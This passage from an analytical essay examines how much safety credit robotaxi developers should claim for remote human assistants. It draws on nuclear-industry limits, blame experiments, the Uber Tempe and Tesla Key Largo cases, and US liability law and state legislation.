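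Even a person in the driver's seat would usually be too slow. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments on takeovers inside cars, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Under SPAR-H, the remote assistant has inadequate time, so failure is certain. The developer should therefore claim no credit for the assistant, however skilled, and has to control this hazard through the automation alone.

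Many hazards fall between these two cases. A car might detect a confusing lane closure 15 seconds ahead and be able to slow down while it waits for help. Whether to credit human fallback in that case depends on how quickly assistants understand such scenes in practice, and on whether the car can still stop safely if they don't understand in time.

### Cost pressure

Critics reply that a company can set sensible bounds and later relax them. Koopman expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest remote staff that regulators allow. A careful company could lose business to one that hires untrained people, gives them a few seconds per call and reprimands them for being slow. He also expects some companies to hand requests to a chatbot, reasoning that the adviser isn't responsible for safety anyway.

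The safety case could stay the same while s falls. Suppose a developer measures s at 0.95 with experienced assistants who have plenty of time. Over the next two years, it doubles the number of cars per assistant and introduces a timer. Each change might look like a routine saving to the manager who approves it, but s falls to 0.5. In the earlier example, where people intervene in 90 per cent of hazards, the unresolved hazards would rise from 1.45 to 5.5 per million miles.

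Hospitals are a partial parallel. Rudin and colleagues cite a study that compared ratios from four to eight patients per nurse and found that eight cost the least and had the highest mortality. The cheapest staffing can therefore be the most dangerous, but the study doesn't show that robotaxi companies will choose it. These companies also have a strong reason to be careful, since Koopman himself warns that one that cuts human involvement too far could go out of business after a high-profile crash.

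A supporter of bounded credit could answer that the bounds should include the working conditions under which the company measured s. If reply times, staff experience or the number of cars per assistant moved outside the tested range, the company would lose the credit and have to restrict its service or show that it was safe enough without the credit. That could work if someone outside the company could check the logs. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so the public could not tell when conditions had moved outside the bounds.

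## Proposals to cap or disallow credit

Instead of relying on bounds that a developer can later loosen, a regulator could fix a limit in advance, which would apply however well the company says its staff perform. Such a limit can take four forms:

- **A cap on the number** sets the most credit a developer may claim for a person, whatever the evidence. For instance, human help might never count for more than a tenfold reduction in hazards.
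- **A time window** rules out credit for anything a person does in the first seconds or minutes after a fault.
- **A functional ban** rules out credit for particular tasks, such as avoiding a collision or bringing the vehicle to a stop.
- **A two-way test** makes the developer show that the system is acceptably safe both with the person's help and without it.

The effect of a two-way test depends on its thresholds. If the regulator uses the same threshold with and without human help, the automation has to be safe enough alone, and human fallback gets no credit. A regulator could also tolerate more risk without help than with it, say 5 hazards per million miles instead of 2. Under those thresholds, the earlier system A, which had 2 hazards per million miles and no staff, would pass. System B, which had 2 when its staff were available and 10 when they were not, would fail because 10 exceeds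 the limit of 5.

### What a cap does to a claim

Suppose a robotaxi meets 10 hazards per million miles that its automation cannot resolve. Its developer claims that people intervene in 99 per cent of them and succeed 99 per cent of the time when they do. That leaves 10 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.2, unresolved hazards per million miles.

| Rule | Reduction allowed | Hazards remaining per million miles |
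|---|---|---|
| Full claim | About 50-fold | 0.2 |
| Tenfold cap | 10-fold | 1 |
| No credit | None | 10 |

Hazards caused by bad answers come on top of these figures under every rule.

In their safety analyses, chemical plants and refineries commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which amounts to assuming that the operator will fail at least one time in ten.

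A cap also limits how many hazards the automation can produce before human help. If a regulator allowed at most 0.5 hazards per million miles and capped the credit for human help at a tenfold reduction, the automation could produce no more than 5 per million miles, however good the developer's staff were. The developer in the example, whose vehicle produces 10, would have to halve that number by improving the vehicle.

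Even a capped figure can be too optimistic. In the first worked example, which also started from 10 hazards, people left 1.45 unresolved, more than the capped figure of 1. A developer would still need evidence for any credit it claimed below the cap.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators already limit what a safety case may assume about operators. The best-known rule comes from the British regulator ONR's guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), which states that after a safety system starts, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes". If a fault could cause harm sooner, the plant's equipment should respond automatically.

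WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, uses the same figure for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises, in guidance that ONR quotes, that "credit should not be taken for operator diagnosis" in a conservative analysis until a specified time has passed. It gives 30 minutes for action in the control room and 60 minutes for action elsewhere in the plant as examples.

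During those 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should stop them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake when they shut off the backup pumps.

The rule sets a minimum, and the plant's owner may have to allow longer. Suppose an alarm sounds and operators need 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and plan a response. The safety case can credit their actions only from minute 30. If the response takes 10 minutes and has to be complete by minute 45, they have 5 minutes to spare. If diagnosis and planning take 40 minutes instead, they finish the response at minute 50, which is too late, and the owner has to change the design or automate the response.

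The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It requires designers to provide enough automatic protection, such as a large enough supply of cooling water, to cover that period. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for each fault and plant.

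The 30-minute rule has exceptions. ONR would consider crediting a crane driver with a faster response, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, and the right action is always to stop. It also considers credit for early action at existing plants case by case. The rule does not apply to probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers use their best estimate of how long people take to respond.

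A 30-minute window would be useless in traffic, where a crash can be over in a second, but a vehicle regulator could apply the same principle with a shorter window, perhaps 30 seconds. The remote assistants in the earlier level-crossing example had only 20 seconds to reply, so the developer could claim no credit for them and would have to keep its cars from stopping on the tracks. The assistants would also no longer be named as the safeguard against a hazard they had little time to prevent.

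The crane driver's case suggests a reasonable exception for some robots. A worker who is already watching a warehouse robot, with a hand on its stop button, is in a similar position, unlike a remote assistant who has just connected to an unfamiliar scene.

### Limits on how reliable people may be

Nuclear regulators also question very low estimates of human error. In guidance from 2005, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, suggests that when operators have several chances to intervene in an accident, the estimated probability that they fail at all of them should "not be below ~0.00001", or 1 in 100,000, unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The NRC's reason is that it is hard to rule out events that analysts do not usually model, such as "a heart attack".

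In its guidance on human reliability analysis, ONR draws inspectors' attention to claims below the same figure. It warns that when the combined estimate is very low, unpredicted errors could become the main source of failure.

Analysts can reach such low figures by multiplying the probabilities of several human errors without checking whether the errors are linked. In the NRC's example, three errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, give a combined probability of 1 in a million. Suppose a robotaxi company has three people check each answer, and each is wrong 1 time in 100. If all three look at the same blurred image, the second and third might each repeat the first person's mistake half the time. All three would then be wrong 1 time in 400, which is 2,500 times the rate found by multiplying.

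Little evidence supports the exact limits. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the American electricity industry's research institute, reviewed the limits in use and concluded that "none is grounded on objective evidence". It describes a limit as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

EPRI proposed limits that vary with working conditions. For a simple task, the lowest acceptable failure probability would be:

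- 1 in 10,000 if operators are short of time or might be distracted;
- 1 in 100,000 if they have practised the task and have significant time, clear procedures and a low workload;
- 1 in a million if they also have ample time and many signs that they need to act.

EPRI's informal survey of six American utilities found no common practice for setting a minimum probability of human error. Some had no minimum for a single action. One had a written minimum of 1 in 10,000 but used 1 in 1,000 in practice. Most of the utilities rarely needed a minimum for single actions because their usual methods did not produce probabilities that low.

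None of these nuclear limits would affect the robotaxi claim. Its developer says people fail to resolve about 2 per cent of hazards, which is 2,000 times the NRC's limit. A tenfold cap assumes that they fail at least 10 per cent of the time, which is 10,000 times the NRC's limit. The nuclear precedent therefore supports capping credit, but not specifically at tenfold. A stricter cap for remote staff would need its own justification, perhaps that they have less time and information than a reactor crew.

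### Why a ceiling might apply to good data

The developer's 2 per cent could come from accurate measurements. About 150 successes in a row would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that people fail less than 2 per cent of the time, but all 150 could come from ordinary days.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9 of the 10 hazards per million miles arise in ordinary conditions and 1 arises in an emergency such as a city-wide blackout. Staff fail to resolve 2 per cent of the ordinary hazards, which leaves 0.18. In the emergency they are overwhelmed and fail 90 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.9. The total is then 1.08 unresolved hazards per million miles, which is much closer to the capped figure of 1 than to the developer's 0.2.

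A supporter of bounded credit would tell the developer to test its staff in a simulated blackout and lower the claim. That would work for blackouts and any other emergency the developer thought to simulate, but the ceiling is meant to cover emergencies it did not think of. ONR also cautions that operating data may be incomplete because people may not report all their failures.

### What vehicle rules already exclude

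European rules for fully automated vehicles come close to banning credit for human fallback in practice. As Kröger and Brettin describe them, a vehicle that cannot cope, or that reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for, must start a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle may have to stop because it has lost its radio connection, so it must be able to do so without a remote person. A developer therefore cannot meet the requirement by relying on a remote operator to stop the vehicle.

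The EU also restricts what the operator may do. Under the EU definition quoted by DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, a "remote intervention operator" may carry out an on-board operator's tasks from a distance when it is safe, but "shall not drive" the vehicle.

Under the rules, a person then helps the vehicle leave its stopped state. German regulations call this person the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervision. According to Kröger and Brettin, the supervisor checks the manoeuvres that the stationary vehicle proposes and accepts one if necessary. If the vehicle requests an alternative, the supervisor must suggest one. Swiss rules are stricter when a vehicle cannot move off by itself, allowing only a driver at the scene to move it.

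The EU largely leaves the procedure after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual. But if a remote operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept, the vehicle must have cameras that show its interior and surroundings. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for removing a vehicle when nobody can fix the cause of the stop.

A functional ban on remote help that covers only the stop does not make the restart safe. It would not have prevented the Waymo incident in Austin, where the car had already stopped for the school bus when a remote agent's wrong answer led it to drive past the bus.

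The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 is now numbered 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The United Nations (2026) issued formal notice of the adopted text on 30 July. The regulation will enter into force, on the date given in the text, for each party to the underlying agreement that has not objected or chosen not to apply it.

In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group describes the regulation as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A fixed ceiling on human credit would fit poorly with that approach. Neither UNECE's account nor Kröger and Brettin's review of the European rules describes a binding numerical cap for remote operators.

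Officials were still working out what the regulation means by remote help. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. In both, a person helps with tactical functions while the automation keeps performing the entire driving task. This would establish that the automation is driving, but it would not set how much credit the person's help may earn.

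### Limits proposed for remote operators

Engineers and companies have proposed restrictions on credit for remote operators that are closer to a ban than a cap. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, by engineers at TU Braunschweig and Vay, argues that a sufficiently reliable radio link is almost impossible to guarantee. Its rule therefore gives the operator no credit for protecting the vehicle once the connection fails, though the operator can still be useful.

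Industry guidance keeps remote assistants out of safety-critical functions, which resembles a functional ban. Aurora's rule for unanswered requests is half of a two-way test. None of these positions quantifies the credit. The tenfold cap in the worked example comes from process plants, and a regulator who wanted one for robotaxis would have to justify it separately.

### Arbitrary numbers

A fixed limit on credit may be poorly chosen, and it can even make the safer of two services look worse. Suppose one robotaxi service has 10 hazards per million miles before human help and actually has 0.2 afterwards, while another has 0.9 and no human help. If the cap credits human help with at most a tenfold reduction, the first service scores 1 and the second scores 0.9. A regulator comparing these scores would prefer the second, although it has more than four times as many unresolved hazards.

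EPRI describes similar distortions in nuclear power. The NRC's suggested value may have been meant to prompt analysts to check their work, but many treated it as absolute. When inspectors assessed events at shut-down reactors, the value moved some findings from very low risk into a more serious category. A limit that represents unknown causes also gives engineers nothing to repair. EPRI warns that if the limit becomes the largest contributor to the estimated risk, it can draw attention away from faults engineers could fix.

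A defender can answer that the first service, like system B, gets much worse if human help fails, while the second stays at 0.9. A regulator may reasonably prefer the second even if it is somewhat less safe on average. An arbitrary number, such as a 30 mph speed limit, can also be useful because people know it in advance and can easily check it.

To rely less on the chosen number, EPRI suggests that analysts work out how often people would have to fail before the decision changed, and then ask whether that is plausible. If a regulator accepts at most 1.5 hazards per million miles and the robotaxi has 10 before human help, people must resolve at least 85 per cent of them. The regulator can then ask whether the staff would still manage 85 per cent during a storm, with twice the usual number of calls and some colleagues unable to get to work. It does not need to decide whether the true figure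 is 90 or 98 per cent.

This approach is more flexible than a cap, and it focuses the dispute on a question people can investigate. However, the regulator needs access to the company's staffing plans and test results to judge the answer, and a cap was attractive because it avoided that need.

### People who earn no credit

A company may spend less on remote staff if their work does not help it pass its safety assessment. Under a tenfold cap on credit, staff who miss 10 per cent of hazards earn the same credit as staff who miss 2 per cent. If there are 10 hazards per million miles, the better staff would prevent 0.8 more per million miles. In a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, they would prevent 160 more hazards a year, but the company would earn no extra credit in its safety case.

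The owner of a nuclear plant may show that the risk is acceptable even if operators always fail, and then argue that it need not study the operators' work in detail. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns that such arguments can be used to justify lower standards in the design of equipment and tasks, and may create a culture that accepts human error. It therefore requires evidence that people can do any safety-significant task, whatever the calculated risk.

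A vehicle regulator could likewise refuse to count remote assistants as a reduction in risk while still requiring training, tested workloads and a maximum reply time. The safety case would also have to include hazards caused by the assistants' wrong answers, which would give the company a reason to keep those answers accurate. This requirement would do less to address hazards that assistants fail to resolve, because a failure to answer would not count as a wrong answer.

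Companies would keep paying for remote staff because they also need them to keep their cars moving. But a company that values staff only for keeping cars moving may reward speed more than care, so the duties would have to cover the quality of answers as well as their speed.

Some supporters of a cap would welcome the shift in spending. If the developer halves its hazards from 10 to 5 by improving the software, its capped total falls from 1 to 0.5, while better staff would leave that total unchanged. The incentive is sensible if the main worry is masking, but it could lead to more deaths if better software is years away and the developer could hire and train more assistants this month.

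### When stopping is dangerous

A ban on credit for remote help assumes that the vehicle can do something safe without it, usually stopping. *When Stopping Fails* collects incidents of trouble caused by stopping. In 2026 a self-driving car stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

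These are publicly reported cases, so they show that stopping can fail but not how often it does. Some of the engineers behind the TU Braunschweig proposal had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking this way can be unsafe. In their view, a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

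A person can make such stops less dangerous by ending them sooner. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge stops by how often they happen, how risky the vehicle's position is and how quickly somebody resolves the problem. Suppose a robotaxi stops beside fast traffic 5 times per million miles and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision for each minute it stays there. If it waits 40 minutes each time for a recovery crew, the stops cause 0.02 collisions per million miles. If a remote operator gets it moving safely after 4 minutes, they cause 0.002. A complete ban on credit would treat the two services as equally safe.

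Defenders of a ban can narrow it to the period before the vehicle stops, as the European rules in effect do. The developer could then claim credit for an operator who shortens a dangerous stop, provided it had evidence of how long that takes. Defenders can also argue that a car that stops on a motorway or in front of an ambulance has a fault in its automation, which the developer should fix so that the car stops in a better place. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on how to read the UN regulation, gives this argument some support. It says that even automated features that do not rely on a human fallback must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules.

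Better stopping places would help with many of the incidents, but a car with a failed steering motor or a dead battery may be unable to reach one. Someone then has to retrieve it, and the danger depends on how long that takes. Regulators may also struggle to learn how often cars stop in bad places. In an April 2026 comment published by UNECE, SAE noted that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle successfully reaches its stopped state in an unsafe location. A regulator that banned credit for remote help would need those reports to find out whether companies had responded by letting their cars stop in dangerous places more often.

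## Whether blame falls on the operator in practice

Elish's cases show that operators sometimes take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented, but not how often this happens or whether it happens to staff who work far from the machine. Later evidence is mixed. In experiments, people blame a machine less when it shared control with a person, though the effect was small in a nationally representative sample. Arizona prosecutors won a conviction against a safety driver and never charged her employer. A Florida jury put most of the fault on a driver but ordered the carmaker to pay most of the damages.

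### Experiments on shared control

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to watch and step in. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. In others, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake.

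Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two answers. Participants rated the person and the machine (or its maker) separately, and the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver scored about 64 points higher than the other in the first study and 58 points higher in the second. It made little difference whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine. When both made a mistake, the person scored higher in all five studies, by widely varying amounts:

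| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the person (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A written story with clear mistakes | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same kind of story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | A mock news article, as in study 4 | 2.6 |

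The gap in the first two studies arose because participants blamed the machine less when a person was involved, which is the protective effect that Elish describes. In study 1, a machine that was the main driver scored 57 if its backup was a person and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In study 2, it scored 60 with a human backup and 76 when it drove alone. Participants rated people and machines as about equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine probably don't explain the difference.

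The effect may be weak among the general public. The gap was 10.7 points in study 4, which recruited participants from an online work platform, but 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, in study 5, which used a national sample. The two studies had the same design, so the change of participants is the most likely reason the gap shrank. Study 3 is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper, reported no effect of driver type in the dilemma stories. That analysis used a different statistical model and 586 participants. The published analysis left out the ratings of the car's programmer, which cut the number of participants to 389.

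Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be lenient with manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake, leaving manufacturers little reason to improve their designs. They point out that American carmakers largely escaped liability for injured occupants before the 1960s, because people blamed crashes on bad driving. Carmakers made their cars safer in a crash only after the law required it. This history is a better argument for regulation than the experiments are, since a gap of 2.6 points on a questionnaire is a poor guide to what jurors will do after hearing weeks of evidence.

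In every story, the person was inside the car, so the results apply most directly to safety drivers and owners of cars with driver assistance, and only by analogy to remote assistants.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's software. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

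The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to reduce false alarms, so Vasquez got only 0.2 seconds' warning. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

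Vasquez was looking down. The police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme, while she said she had been using a work messaging app. Green, a specialist in human perception, points out in *Death By Uber 4* that Vasquez had completed the same test route more than 70 times. Green also notes that Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly, and failing to protect adequately against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

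Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing. He argues that if inattention is the normal result of watching a reliable machine for hours, the cause lies with whoever set up the job. He suspects that investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for the last event before a crash, and "contributing factor" for anything earlier. The public takes the probable cause to be the culprit and treats contributing factors as background. He sees the same habit in the often-quoted figure that human error is involved in 94 per cent of crashes, which counts crashes in which the driver had the last chance to avoid the collision. The agency that published the figure warned against reading it as a measure of fault.

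Green goes further than the evidence requires when he puts much of the responsibility on Herzberg and argues that Vasquez should not have been charged because some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Even if that is correct, Green can be right about the operator's job, because few people would stay attentive through 70 uneventful laps. But if Vasquez chose to watch a programme, that would still be misconduct.

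Only the operator, Vasquez, was prosecuted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor decided that the company was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial jury decided whether the job she had been given was reasonable.

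The Vasquez case is the strongest modern example of a moral crumple zone in road transport, and some of the same reasons for blaming the operator would apply in a control centre. Vasquez's lapse was on video and took no expertise to understand, whereas Uber's failings were spread over months of decisions by many people. A remote assistant's wrong answer leaves a similarly clear record of who gave it and when.

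Other parts of the Vasquez case apply less well to remote assistants. Vasquez had to notice danger unprompted, whereas a remote assistant responds to a call. Still, an assistant who has approved hundreds of routine requests could grow careless. Vasquez could also brake and steer, so prosecutors could treat her as a driver. The criminal law on driving is harder to apply to an assistant who taps "No" on a screen in another state.

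### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A driver's mistake does not always protect the company. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

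In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, even though the jury placed most of the fault on McGee. Tesla said it would appeal.

As in the experiments, the jurors blamed the driver more than the manufacturer when both were at fault. But their award is at odds with the fear that juries will excuse manufacturers. Punitive damages depend on how the company behaved, so jurors who hold a driver mainly responsible can still penalise the company heavily for its own part.

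McGee's case is only a limited guide to how blame would fall on remote staff, because he was a customer. A carmaker can say that a customer ignored its warnings, but a robotaxi company would find it much harder to distance itself from a remote assistant whom it or its contractor hired and trained.

### "Human error" in Austin

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) went beyond the NTSB's findings on the 12 January incident, since the article itself says the agency had not yet determined the probable cause. The article also describes Waymo's software recall and more than 20 reports of its cars passing school buses in Austin, so anyone who read it would learn that the remote agent's answer was only part of the problem.

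The choice of headline matters because the experiments found a much larger gap in blame when only one driver made a mistake than when both did. If readers learn only that the car stopped correctly and a human agent then gave it a wrong answer, the case resembles the stories in which only the second driver went wrong, where the driver at fault scored about 60 points higher for blame than the other. If readers also learn that the software was supposed to reject dangerous advice and didn't, both have made a mistake, and the agent might score only 3 to 17 points higher. Mentioning the software's failure could therefore affect the agent's share of blame far more than any general bias in favour of machines.

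The agent faced fewer public consequences than Vasquez did. School Bus Fleet gave the agent's location but no name, and even the "human error" headline attributed the illegal passing to Waymo. A later School Bus Fleet article mentioned the agent's wrong answer alongside Waymo's recall and a Senate investigation into the whole industry's use of remote staff. Federal investigators directed their inquiries at Waymo. What happened to the agent inside the company is not public, but Waymo's policy of withdrawing an agent's certification immediately after a mistake suggests that agents can be penalized without any press coverage.

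One headline about an incident without injuries is weak evidence of a pattern, but it shows how easily a preliminary finding about one person's answer can become the explanation for the whole event.

### Who answers for a remote assistant in court

If a remote assistant's bad advice causes a crash, who is liable depends on state law. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, put the question to Susanna Gallun, a lawyer who researches transport policy at the University of Texas at Austin. Gallun explained that under ordinary negligence law, an employer is liable for its employees' careless driving, so a victim could sue the company for an employee's mistake. But some states' laws name the automated driving system as the driver, which leaves liability for remote assistance unclear.

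Texas is one of those states. Gallun said that claims based on a driver's conduct disappear there, and that victims must rely on theories such as product liability. They may then have to show that the software was defective, which can require experts to analyze it. In Alabama, a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle counts as its operator under traffic and criminal law. That person could be charged with drunk driving like a driver in the cab, and the company could still be liable as the employer.

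Neither arrangement makes the operator solely responsible for paying the victim. In Alabama the operator risks prosecution, but the company can still be sued for damages. In Texas the operator is better protected, but the victim has a harder time proving a case. The Texas outcome is what Koopman calls accountability laundering.

Koopman imagines a case under Oklahoma's law, which makes the automated system responsible for traffic violations. A tired, poorly trained teenager in another country, working against a timer, tells a robotaxi that the light is green and that the shape on the crossing is a shadow. The car kills a pedestrian. Koopman concludes that nobody would be responsible for the death, even though a human driver who did the same could be found negligent. He probably overstates this, since Gallun's account allows for a claim against the manufacturer.

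### Making the company answer for bad advice

Under Koopman's preferred rule, the manufacturer is liable for negligent driving whenever its computer is in charge, even if a human assistant gave the computer bad advice. The victim would not have to find the assistant or prove a defect in the code, because the court would judge the car's behaviour by the standard for a human driver.

The earlier invented example shows the effect on credit. In it, a robotaxi still has 1.95 hazards per million miles with human help. Of these, 1 never reaches a person, 0.45 reach a person who fails to resolve them, and 0.5 come from bad answers. The company would be responsible for only 1 of the 1.95 if the law blamed staff for their own mistakes, and for all 1.95 if the law held the company responsible for everything.

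If the company claims that its staff succeed 95 per cent of the time but they really succeed 60 per cent of the time, the hazards they fail to resolve rise from 0.45 to 3.6, and the total rises to 5.1. A company that could blame its staff would still be liable for only 1, so claiming too much credit and training people too little would not increase its liability. Under Koopman's rule it could still claim credit, but it would be liable for all 5.1, including the increase caused by its staff performing worse than claimed.

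The rule also gives the company no reason to stop its cars from requesting help. The company would be liable whether a car made a mistake on its own or followed a wrong answer, so it would do best to have its cars request help whenever that reduces the total harm.

A liability rule, though, takes effect only after somebody is hurt and sues. The Austin car passed the bus without hitting anyone, so there was no injury to sue over, and a company could keep claiming too much credit through years of near misses. Koopman also wants companies to remain responsible when they hire remote staff through a contractor, since they could otherwise escape the rule by outsourcing the work.

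### Giving a person full charge

Koopman thinks the computer should hand over completely to a qualified human driver when it cannot handle a situation, with the manufacturer keeping the car safe during the change. He expects that remote driving will often not be feasible, in which case the car would need a safety driver on board.

Treating the person in charge as the driver would remove most of the credit a company could claim for a fallback. The company could no longer call the same person a mere adviser in court and a safeguard in its safety argument. It would also have to pay for people with proper controls and enough time to understand the scene, which would give it a strong reason to reduce how often they are needed.

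The last resort in this plan can fail, as it did in Tempe, where Vasquez was on board with full controls and still did not prevent the crash. Putting a person in charge makes it clear who is responsible, but it does not mean that people can do the job well.

### Accountability for operators

A legislature could instead hold assistants responsible for negligent advice. Koopman strongly recommends against this because he expects companies to use their employees as moral crumple zones. If a legislature did it anyway, he says, the assistants would need at least a driving licence, monitoring of their performance, enough information about the scene and enough control over the vehicle.

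An assistant has enough control only if they have some power to dispute the task itself. An assistant who must answer "yes" or "no" to a blurred image can avoid a mistake only by luck. If they can also answer "I can't tell", ask for another camera view, or order the car to stay where it is, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for choosing carelessly. They should also be able to contest a reprimand by pointing to the image, the time allowed and the number of other calls waiting. A company that could not produce those records would have a weak basis both for blaming the assistant and for claiming credit for the assistant's work.

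Without such powers, personal liability would make excessive credit more attractive, because there would be somebody else to blame for each hazard assigned to a person. It could also change how people work. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers may learn not to correct a machine's mistakes, so that the machine takes the blame for any crash. An assistant who faces prosecution for a wrong "go", but no penalty for a needless "wait", would have a similar reason to leave cars standing in the road, which would reduce harmful answers but block more ambulances.

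### Licences and logs

Whoever is liable, Koopman wants states to require remote operators to hold a licence for the type of vehicle, complete defined training with retained records, take periodic skill tests, and work where they are subject to legal enforcement, for example in the state where the vehicles run. He also wants companies to keep logs that outsiders can audit, showing which person took part in each interaction.

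Requiring remote operators to hold a driving licence would do little to justify credit for human fallback. A licence shows that someone can drive from the driver's seat, which is a different skill from judging a junction through a camera, and a company might offer it as evidence of a success rate that nobody had measured. A rule on where operators are located matters mainly after a crash, when police or a court need to question them. Periodic tests would support a safety case better, if they used realistic requests for help.

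Auditors could use logs to check claims of credit more directly, by comparing the claimed values of c, s and e with what happened. But a log that recorded only the assistant's identity and answer would mostly make it easier to blame the assistant. To judge whether the job was reasonable, an auditor would also need a record of what the assistant saw, how long they had to answer, which answers were available, and whether the software checked the answer before acting on it.

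### New rules for remote staff

In February 2026 only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, according to Senator Markey's office. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September. The bill requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a US driving licence, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office.

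If the licence rule for "remote drivers" covers only people who directly control a vehicle's motion, it leaves out most of the staff whose answers robotaxi companies rely on. A company would then have another reason to describe its staff as advisers, however much credit it took for their work. The March version of the bill also set requirements for remote assistants, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

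Another part of the law will let local authorities penalize companies up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and from 2028 companies must provide stronger operator support, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A stop like the one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout could exceed the 30-minute limit. The penalty applies regardless of which employee was slow to answer, and it gives companies a reason to have enough people available. But a $10,000 penalty may cost a large company less than hiring the extra staff.

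The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (April 2026) objected that the bill's rules were rigid and departed from performance-based standards. The objection has some force for the rules on licences and locations, which are only stand-ins for good work. But a regulator can't apply a performance standard without the kind of data the companies refused to give Senator Markey.

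The District of Columbia is considering rules that deal more directly with working conditions. A revised bill from November 2026 would let the district's regulator limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to vehicles and require a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Limits on hours and ratios would help keep a measured success rate valid.

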